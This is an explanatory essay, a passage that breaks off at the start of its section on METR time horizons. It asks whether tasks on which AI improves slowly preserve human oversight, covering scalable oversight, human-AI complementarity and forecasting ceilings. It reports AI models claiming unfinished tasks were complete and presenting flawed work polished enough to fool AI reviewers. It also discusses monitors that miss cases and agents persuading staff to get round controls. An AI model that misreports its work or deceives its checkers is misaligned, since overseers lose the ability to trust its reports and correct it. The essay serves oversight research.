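# Which Safety-Relevant Tasks Resist Scaling, and Whether That Protects Human Oversight

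## Human oversight and what it means for a task to resist scaling

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to judge, correct and, where needed, stop AI systems during training, testing and deployment. Developers depend on it, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of that duty, interprets the article as requiring a person who can override the system, not just someone who is present. The duty has been postponed until 2 December 2027 for systems used in hiring, credit, education and the courts.

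AI systems now outperform people at many tasks, which makes it harder for people to check them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, calls their abilities "jagged", because the same system can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. Some oversight plans rely on this unevenness by reserving for people the tasks they are expected to keep doing better than AI, such as judging long-run consequences or reading social situations. That expectation is safest where a task resists scaling, meaning that AI improves at it slowly, stays the same or gets worse as developers add computation, data and training.

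### The jobs that make up oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its behaviour poses a risk. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to see when to act and enough control to do it. Someone who is responsible for a system but can't control it provides only an illusion of oversight. For a large AI model, oversight consists of five tasks: stating what people want, judging outputs during training, testing before release, monitoring in use, and deciding whether to pause or stop.

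People state what they want through written rules or examples of good and bad answers. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. Any flaw in these rules or examples carries into training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, gives the example of answer length. Reward models, the programs that learn to predict which answers people prefer, tend to score longer answers higher. This may be because raters liked informative answers, which are often long, and the reward model learned to favour length.

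Those raters do the second job, comparing a model's answers during training so that the reward model can learn from their preferences. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that when raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training can reward misleading or flattering output. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that oversight today still "bottoms out in human judgement", so a hurried rater's mistakes can end up in the model.

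Before release, testers measure what a model can do and red-team it, meaning they try to make it misbehave. Shah and colleagues would give testers advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because attackers may put in much more effort. Some of this work now happens earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

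A deployed model can produce more than people have time to read, so another AI system often reviews its output first. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that monitors OpenAI's coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with some autonomy. The monitor examines the agents' actions and internal reasoning in finished sessions, then sends suspicious cases to people, who can correct its false alarms but never see the cases it misses.

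The last job is to stop a system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Making that decision is slower and harder. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its AI development for two weeks, its first pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A written policy had committed the company to pausing once a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, but the company still had to judge whether its unreleased model Astra had reached that level.

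In practice the jobs overlap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on that behaviour, and later restored access under closer monitoring. The jobs still require different abilities. A rater choosing between two answers needs a sense of quality and a few minutes, while a manager deciding whether to suspend a training run has to weigh consequences over months. Anyone who claims that people will keep an advantage therefore has to specify the job in which it would matter.

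### How AI systems improve

Developers build a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it, and over weeks or months the model acquires broad knowledge. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Performance can also rise after training if the model uses more computation on each answer and writes out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") first. Scaling means adding computation, data or training at any of these points. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs, and recent ones have come increasingly from the later stages.

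Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A programming exercise with automatic tests is a verifiable task, meaning that a computer can check the result quickly and with little compute. The model might write a thousand solutions, of which forty pass, and training then makes programs like those forty more likely. The cycle can repeat within minutes. Choosing which research project a laboratory should fund is a judgment task, which has no quick or agreed check. The model can write a thousand proposals just as easily, but no program can grade them, and the laboratory may wait years to learn which was best.

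In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei turns this contrast into a rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In Wei's sense, a task is easy to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties.

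The main evidence for the rule is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But Wei also points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. The evidence is therefore strong for verifiable tasks, but few popular benchmarks test the rule's prediction of slow progress on judgment tasks.

Human ratings can replace an automatic check, for example when raters compare answers. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when raters cannot assess the work, their approval does not show that an answer is correct. Judgment tasks also vary widely. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of the post expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much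 sooner than the others.

### Four meanings of "resists scaling"

People use the phrase for four different patterns:

- No progress: AI gets no better at the task, however much computation developers add.
- A gap in rate: AI improves at the task more slowly than elsewhere, so the task falls further behind the rest.
- A gap in level: AI is behind on the task but improves there as fast as elsewhere.
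- Inverse scaling: larger or longer-reasoning models do worse than smaller or quicker ones. This would happen if, say, a bigger model reproduced a popular misconception more faithfully.

If AI is worse at one task than another but improves equally fast at both, the gap only delays when it matches human experts on the weaker task. Suppose human experts score 80 at both writing code and reading a negotiation, on a scale with no upper limit. If AI starts at 60 on code and 30 on negotiation and gains 10 points a year on each, it matches the experts on code after two years and on negotiation after five.

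| Year | AI score, writing code | AI score, reading a negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 |
| 5 | 110 | 80 |

The two curves always stay 30 points apart, but AI still matches the experts on code in year 2 and on negotiation in year 5. The delay is the gap divided by the yearly gain, 30 / 10 = 3 years. If progress on both tasks were twice as fast, the delay would be a year and a half.

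A gap in the rate of improvement lasts longer. If AI gained only 4 points a year on negotiation, its score there would be 50 in year 5, and the distance between the curves would have grown from 30 points to 60. AI would still match the experts after 12.5 years. The human advantage would be permanent only if the negotiation curve flattened out below 80 or turned downward.

A single measurement cannot distinguish these patterns, since a task on which AI scores 30 today may be on any of the four paths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, included solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By May OpenAI had announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The experts were right about what AI could do at the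 time, but they could infer little from that about how long the limit would last. To estimate that, researchers need repeated measurements, such as those of how long a task AI agents can complete.

### Doing a task and checking it

Human oversight depends on whether a person can check a task once AI has done it, but most comparisons between people and AI measure who does the task better. Checking a task can be easier or harder than doing it, as Wei's examples show. A team of engineers may need years to build a large website, but any user can quickly see whether it works. Someone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general takes years. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it.

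Many oversight plans assume that checking work is easier than doing it. Leike (2024), in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, named this as the common theme of research on oversight. Shah and colleagues compare it to the distinction in computer science between problems that a computer can solve quickly (the class P) and problems whose solutions it can check quickly (the class NP). They acknowledge that some problems lie outside both classes, and that some AI output may be too difficult for a person to evaluate. Checking can even be harder than doing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

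So doing a task better than AI may be neither necessary nor sufficient for overseeing it usefully. The user who checks the website cannot build it, yet can report that a button does nothing. The same user would miss a hidden security hole, and Leike raised the worry that a capable model could slip in subtle vulnerabilities like this. An expert who writes better code than the model could find the hole by going through every line, but that skill is of little use without the time to apply it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human checkers long before its difficulty does.

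### Scalable oversight and the points in dispute

Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, is a family of methods that use AI to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, pictured the problem as two crossing curves, where models' ability to produce work rises past people's ability to supervise it. The methods aim to make the supervision curve rise too. In debate, one of the best-known methods, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judge decides between them. Shah and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a contract of several thousand pages. Lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but if a second AI system points to a few suspect lines, a person can quickly judge whether they contain a flaw. Debate works only if lying without getting caught is harder than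 exposing a lie, and researchers are still studying whether that holds. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production, and the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank them for agents in real use.

A person still makes the final call in these schemes, so the abilities people retain matter even when AI does most of the checking. How much protection those abilities offer depends on which tasks lag, in which of the four ways, and whether those tasks are part of oversight. For example, the February list of things AI could not do also included household work by robots, but being better at housework does not help anyone monitor a coding agent. Where the task is relevant, people's advantage still has to improve the overseer's decisions. Bridgers warned that raters who trust an AI assistant too much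 can do worse than they would alone on the cases where the assistant is wrong. People also need to know how long the advantage will last, because a plan that relies on it needs a replacement ready before AI catches up.

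## The case for relying on human advantages

People who want to keep humans in charge of AI give three separate reasons why this will remain worthwhile. The first, complementarity, is that people and AI make different mistakes, so the two together can judge better than either alone. The second is that some tasks have a performance ceiling, and AI cannot do much better than well-equipped people if they are already close to it. The third is moral and political, and holds that certain decisions belong to people even if AI would make them better. Of these arguments, only one form of complementarity requires people to be more accurate than AI, and only on part of the work.

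### Combining human and AI judgment

Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain, Rory Greig and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind propose complementarity as a way to grade AI output. AI raters could judge output that human raters find too hard, but they have their own weaknesses. If those weaknesses differ from people's, combining human and AI ratings should give developers a better signal for training, testing and monitoring than either alone.

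The group proposes two ways of combining human and AI judgment. Hybridization sends each item to whichever judge is likely to be more reliable on it. Rater assistance leaves the verdict to a person but gives them an AI assistant, such as one that helps check a factual claim.

Say a developer has 1,000 answers to grade, and an AI rater is confident about 800 of them and unsure about the other 200. With invented accuracy figures, hybridization would work like this:

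| Who grades | 800 answers, AI confident | 200 answers, AI unsure | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater alone | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Person alone | 80% | 75% | 79% |
| AI grades the 800, person the 200 | 95% | 75% | 91% |

The person is nine points less accurate than the AI rater overall but still raises the combined accuracy by three points. The gain is the share of answers sent to the person multiplied by the person's lead over the AI rater on those answers, or 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. Hybridization therefore needs people to be more accurate than AI only on a subset of answers, but someone must be able to identify that subset in advance. The weakness of using the AI rater's confidence to identify it is that no person checks the 800 confident grades, 40 of which are wrong.

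Assistance could raise accuracy further on the 200 uncertain answers. A helper that is right only 60% of the time may still find a document that the person would have missed. If it raised the person's accuracy from 75% to 80%, the total would reach 92%. But if the person always deferred to the helper, their accuracy would fall to 60% and the total to 88%, the same as the AI rater alone. Much of the group's research is therefore about how to present AI help so that people neither ignore it nor rely on it too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports gains from both methods on fact-checking, though Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, describe success on realistic tasks as an open question.

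People can also help without being better than AI on any subset of cases, as long as they fail on different cases. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a human reviewer misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 3% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.3), so adding the reviewer cuts misses by 70%. If the reviewer misses everything the monitor misses, the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

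*Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment* relies partly on that reasoning. It announces a new nonprofit, founded by researchers who left Google DeepMind to pursue this agenda, with an initial $11 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. The founders agree that AI will match or exceed people on most tasks, but expect people to keep complementary strengths "for many years to come". They say that most research on scalable oversight replaces human judges with language models, partly because experiments then run faster and cost less, and that developers are neglecting what people can do as a result. They also say that oversight by trusted humans adds an "uncorrelated layer of defense".

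It is unclear how independent human reviewers' errors would be of the monitor's. A reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict first may adopt it, and a well-written excuse for a harmful action may fool both. Humans also have to review the right sessions. OpenAI's reviewers see only the coding sessions its monitor has flagged. To get the benefit in the example, they would also have to read sessions the monitor had passed.

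### Ceilings on what intelligence can do

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI, like electricity, will transform the economy over decades, and that people can steer it as it spreads. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but dispute that this growth must give AI systems power that people cannot check. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings.

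Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI acting alone with people acting with AI. They count AI among the tools that, along with better knowledge, let modern humans do far more than their distant ancestors with much the same brains. They allow for exceptions where speed decides the outcome. In chess, a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. But they think few real tasks are like chess. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole.

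On many other tasks they expect a high "irreducible error", the error that remains because the outcome is partly random. Forecasting shows how this works. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

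p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

For an event with a 70% chance, the first term is 0.21, and no forecaster with the same information can average a lower score. A team that forecasts 60% averages 0.22, only 0.01 worse than the best possible forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams that use simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. Much of the existing research does not test this. In one study they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Neither result shows that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

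A ceiling on forecasting accuracy protects people only if they are near it. A team that forecast 40% for the same event would score 0.30, which leaves AI plenty of room to do better. The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, similarly objected that evolution never selected humans for the best possible Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that they never meant human ability was fixed by biology. Better polls and training improve forecasts, and research done with AI may improve the training. They claim that forecasting takes little computation, so skilled teams with simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information from the available data. Forecasting contests can test this claim.

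Human overseers would only need to perform nearly as well as the AI system. If a company's AI system forecasts that a new product will do no harm, a human team that forecasts about as well can challenge that prediction. A limit on how persuasive AI systems can become would also help, by making it harder for them to talk their overseers out of acting.

### Keeping control without matching the AI

Most of the controls in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay do not require people to match AI at any task. Narayanan and Kapoor see only a limited role for having a person approve every action, because this wastes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person ends up approving actions without checking them, or the company loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer measures from older branches of engineering. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. A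 circuit breaker can halt it when it crosses a set threshold. Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task needs, so an AI agent used to summarise invoices could not pay them. These measures fail if the agent gets round them, for instance by persuading an employee to hand over a password, which is one reason the prediction about persuasion matters so much to the argument.

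The authors expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do, and expect market forces to drive this change. Their evidence comes from self-driving cars. Cruise took more risks than Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. But they concede that the market did much less to make social media safe, because harms there are hard to trace to the product. Oversight of a general-purpose model could resemble either case. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

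Narayanan (2026) updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. Narayanan compared the change in their work to the move from rowing boats to engine-powered ships, whose crews spend their effort on steering. In software, Narayanan estimated, writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job to begin with. Deciding what to build and understanding a program well enough to take responsibility for it have not become quicker. As AI takes over verifiable tasks such as coding, people move to evaluation, which Narayanan called "very resistant to automation".

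The keynote also gave a reason not to leave AI agents alone with important work. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. One with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, while another might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company could safely hand the first agent the tasks it always completes, but someone would have to check everything the second one does. If the pattern held, reliability would keep improving more slowly than accuracy, though the two measures are not on a common scale.

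Newer results partly support the claim about evaluation. An August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* offers early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published results showing that models did worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kapoor was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended work, welcomed the more creative tests, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. One of those tests asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Evaluation may be harder to automate than coding, but AI is getting better at it. METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar"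 on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

In the keynote, Narayanan and Kapoor's framework applies "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. They admit in the 2025 guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens. Such a break is less remote than it was, since METR also reported in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect outside bottlenecks to remain. For example, a medical treatment needs clinical trials that can last 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computation will predict the weather precisely a year ahead.

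### Roles reserved for people

Narayanan ended that part of the keynote with a different argument, that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, even if the systems were aligned. This objection would still apply if AI ran the companies better than people do.

The economist Daniel Susskind has worked out several versions of this idea by asking what work would remain for people if machines were more productive at every economically useful task. One answer is comparative advantage, the principle that explains why countries trade. If an AI system can draft 100 contracts or check 20 in an hour, while a lawyer can draft one or check one, the AI gives up five drafts for each contract it checks and the lawyer gives up only one. If the AI's hours are scarce, the two get more done when the lawyer does some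 of the checking. This is a reason to give the lawyer work, but it doesn't show that the lawyer's checks can be trusted. Susskind also warns that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee much demand for such work or a living wage.

People may also prefer that a human do certain tasks. Chess is as popular as ever even though computers play it better, and a dying patient may want company from someone who can feel what suffering is like. Susskind expects such preferences to weaken if machines get good enough, since few people would insist on a human doctor if a machine became much better.

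Susskind's "moral limits" concern tasks that humans ought to do themselves, such as passing a criminal sentence or deciding to fire a weapon. Some philosophers hold that only humans are capable of moral judgment, and others that only a human can be held responsible. A third view is that there is solidarity in being judged by someone who shares one's nature. Susskind adds that most writing on AI alignment assumes that humans ought to do the aligning.

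These limits last only if they do not depend on results. A common argument for human judges is that they can explain their decisions, but AI might come to give clearer explanations than people do. A doctor pressed to justify a diagnosis, for example, often appeals to intuition. Arguments from responsibility or solidarity hold however much AI improves, because they do not depend on comparing results. Even so, Susskind expects AI to test the convictions of people who make these arguments, as they have to give up more by refusing a better outcome.

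Companies also reserve roles for people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. This statement is about who has authority, not whether people decide better than AI would. A company or the law can keep such a role in place even after AI has caught up with people in every skill, but no rule can preserve the advantage in skill itself.

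But having a role does not make a person effective in it. Suppose a manager who alone can pause a training run relies on a risk summary written by the model in training. If the summary leaves out the worst test result, the manager still has the authority to pause the run but will probably let it continue. The manager does not need to be better than the model at assessing risk to use that authority well. The raw test results, an independent reviewer and time to read may be enough. The Google DeepMind group holds that humans are by definition the source of information about what people value, but whether a training run is dangerous is a question of fact, and the manager can get it wrong.

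## The case against relying on human advantages

Critics of relying on human advantages make two arguments that people often confuse. The catch-up argument is that AI will soon match people at whatever they still do better. The checkability argument is that slow progress on some tasks is itself dangerous. AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check, but safety research and oversight depend on work that is hard to check, so powerful systems could arrive before AI can help supervise them.

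### The catch-up argument

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why human performance should be the limit, since the best human forecasters have kept improving. An observer in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits, one in 2010 at individual "superforecasters", and one in 2020 at teams of superforecasters working without software. Narayanan and Kapoor now put it at teams with simple tools.

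This history doesn't rule out a nearby ceiling, because each improvement may be smaller than the last. A reader of the essay compared this pattern to athletics, where runners keep getting faster by ever smaller margins. The group concedes in a footnote that the limits of forecasting are poorly understood and could be exactly where people are now.

The AI Futures Project reasons similarly about tasks that AI learns slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly developers could expand practice on real roads. The group answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI that learned as efficiently wouldn't need decades of experience. The reader who made the athletics comparison has also taught people to ride motorcycles, and doubted that efficiency is the whole explanation. To turn right, a rider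 has to point the handlebars left, yet beginners do this without noticing when told only to look where they want to go. If people are born with part of the skill, AI may need far more data to acquire it.

Developers also choose what to train on, and they have commercial reasons to work on whatever customers complain about. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes Anthropic models that left large tasks unfinished and reported them as complete. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that within a year this and similar behaviour would be much rarer, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models.

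Some forecasters extend trends to estimate when AI will catch up with humans. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because they now thought the time horizon on coding tasks was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Their medians for AI that at least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half closer. In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines again. People inside AI companies reason similarly, according to a remark by the investor Paul Graham quoted in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*. They told him that they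 still needed several new discoveries and expected to make them "based on the past rate".

The best reply is that these forecasts extend a trend in coding, where a program can score the result. Most of the barriers AI has broken were also on tasks that could be scored. Extending the trend to judgment assumes that AI's judgment lags its coding by a fixed delay, but its judgment may be improving more slowly. In any case, a plan that relies on human strengths may need them for only a few years. The AI Futures Project itself sees auditing and monitoring as most useful early on, when they give people time to find better solutions.

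### The checkability argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, and AI lets it try far more. But trial and error isn't enough to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Anyone advising him has to understand why their advice would lead to a good outcome. Similarly, a police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints, and the figures alone don't show which it did.

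Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between how well we can achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. At first, people would notice when a measure had gone wrong and correct it. As the world grew more complex, that job would become too hard for human reasoning, and people would hand it to systems that were themselves trained on something easy to measure. People could still be better than AI at helping someone think and yet lose control, because that kind of reasoning would no longer steer society.

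Seven years later, Greenblatt found that the gap had grown much larger than expected within programming alone. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) concerns large software jobs that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, such as building a replacement for an existing program. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon for 50% success on these jobs was between a month and several years, around 20 times as long as on METR's test suite. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four.

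On such a job, an AI agent can write tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. Easy checking therefore helps both when developers train the model and when the model works. Greenblatt thinks AI does much better on tasks it can check itself than on tasks only the developer can readily check. The further drop in performance on tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems smaller.

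If the time horizon on both sets of tasks doubled every four months, a twentyfold gap would be a delay of about 17 months, because a factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings. If the horizon on the slower set doubled only every ten months, it would take about 43 months to reach the faster set's current level, and the gap would keep widening in the meantime. Greenblatt suspects that judgment follows the slower pattern. Outside areas where developers use a lot of reinforcement learning, judgment seems to improve mainly through pretraining, where progress may be two to three times slower than in AI overall.

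The twentyfold figure is weak evidence about judgment, because METR's suite also consists of software tasks that a program can grade. Greenblatt estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on the suite, and that this gap isn't growing quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* proposed instead measuring a job by how long each person would need to work on it if unlimited people could share it. Many easily checked jobs would then count as short, since a huge team could finish them even if each member knew little about the whole. Part of the twentyfold gap may therefore come from how well these jobs divide into pieces.

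### How the lag could weaken oversight

Some safety research is easier to evaluate than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "number-go-up" tasks, which have a score to improve, from empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science. People have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people check it mainly by thinking about it. Greenblatt expects that once AI is capable enough, people will have to hand over nearly all safety work to it, including conceptual research.

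In Greenblatt's experience, AI was getting better at making its work look good faster than at making it good. One model, asked to write multi-step questions, put the answer to an intermediate step in the question itself. It presented a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it immediately when Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues. Having a second AI review the work helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer too. These are one researcher's observations on unusually hard tasks, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. METR (2025) had seen a milder form of the problem with earlier AI agents on 18 tasks from real software projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it was, for instance because it lacked adequate tests.

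In April 2026, Greenblatt thought this kind of misleading work probably hurt safety research only modestly more than it hurt research on making AI more capable, but expected the difference to grow as companies fixed the failures that mattered most commercially.

Having AI do more safety research wouldn't necessarily help, because the AIs' errors may be correlated. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* attributes this partly to the AIs sharing weights, training methods and data. If ten studies rested on the same mistaken assumption, they could all be wrong, and a safety assessment that counted them as separate evidence would be far too confident.

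The strongest answer to the checkability argument is that research on more capable AI is hard to check too. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this because it can slow the automation of that research. Greenblatt agrees that most AI research is not easy and cheap to check. Experiments can be very expensive, and someone has to choose which to run and interpret the results. But Greenblatt also thinks a lot of progress comes from fairly uninspired research, which very fast AI engineers could speed up even with mediocre judgment. Companies could also collect better training data for their own research tasks without making AI much better at conceptual safety work.

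Some safety work is easy to measure as well. Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, for which public benchmarks already exist. The best AI methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who each worked on the same benchmarks for up to eight hours. The AI methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So AI can already speed up part of safety research. But the agents' task was to improve a score, and they could make progress because someone had already worked out how to measure the failures.

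### Does ease of checking explain the unevenness?

An analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026 looked for simple properties of METR's tasks that would explain why AI does better on some than on others. Longer tasks are usually harder for AI, so the researcher first removed the effect of length:

residual = actual success rate − success rate predicted from the task's length

If a model is expected to complete 60% of two-hour tasks but completes a particular one in 80% of attempts, the residual is +0.2, and the task is easier for the model than its length suggests. The researcher averaged the residuals of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Another model, GPT-5.4, inspected each task and rated it on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could check its own score with little effort.

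The analysis found little support for any explanation. The researcher had chosen three properties in advance as the most promising, including a version of Greenblatt's "easy to check and needs no new ideas". Their effects were small and uncertain, and one went in the wrong direction. Of the other properties tested, only one, whether an agent could solve the task using approaches it already knew, reached statistical significance, and it did so barely and on only one measure.

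The result doesn't refute the checkability argument, because every task in the suite was a software task with automatic grading, so checkability varied too little for its effect to show. The researcher also suspected problems with the ratings and the measure of difficulty, and still believes that AI's abilities are uneven. But the analysis weakens any plan to use a short checklist to decide which tasks to reserve for people. Even within software, no simple property reliably identified the tasks on which AI did worse than expected.

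A second LessWrong experiment from 2026 suggests that lags can shrink without anyone noticing. Its author asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a published experiment in which two AI debaters argue about which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels at a time to a judge. Each model had three attempts, which the author marked against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, while all three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, although the pass-or-fail results made the ability seem to appear suddenly.

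The author adds that the task would have looked impossible to grade automatically in 2023, because the attempts were too poor to compare. Once models produced partial solutions, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. Some tasks may therefore seem hard to check only because AI is still bad at them. But this is one coding-heavy task with a known answer, so it is weak evidence about choosing a research direction, where even experts may not agree on the requirements.

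### Where the two arguments conflict

The catch-up argument requires lags to close, and the checkability argument requires them to last long enough to do harm. Both can be right if AI becomes dangerous before it can reliably judge safety research. Suppose AI becomes capable of serious damage in year 3 and reliable at judging safety research in year 5. The human advantage is temporary, but for two years people have to supervise dangerous systems without dependable AI help on the hardest questions. That danger would disappear if AI became reliable in year 2. If it never became reliable, the catch-up argument would be wrong about one of the most important tasks.

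The arguments may also apply to different tasks. Greenblatt expects quick improvement on failures that are easy to notice and measure, but thinks similar failures will very likely persist where experts disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. People may therefore keep their advantage longest on the questions where AI can help them least. Christiano's concern could still hold even if AI caught up on those questions, because a system able to help Bob think might still be trained to win his vote.

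Evidence that the lag will last helps defenders of human advantages answer the catch-up argument, but it also means a longer wait for AI that can help with oversight. If human advantages are about to disappear, overseers need a replacement ready, but if the lag is the danger, researchers should try to shorten it. Greenblatt urges safety researchers to work on making AI useful for conceptual research. If they succeed, people will lose one of the advantages that the founders of Sampura, the nonprofit built around complementarity, expect them to keep for many years.

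## Long tasks

A week-long project gives an AI agent much more to keep track of than a five-minute one, and many more chances to go wrong. If agents kept failing at long projects, people could keep planning and reviewing those projects even after AI had taken over the individual pieces. Researchers have measured this possible human advantage more often than most others. METR has published estimates of the length of task that AI agents can complete, covering more than 30 models, which is enough to see whether the advantage is shrinking.

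### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI's abilities in human terms. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

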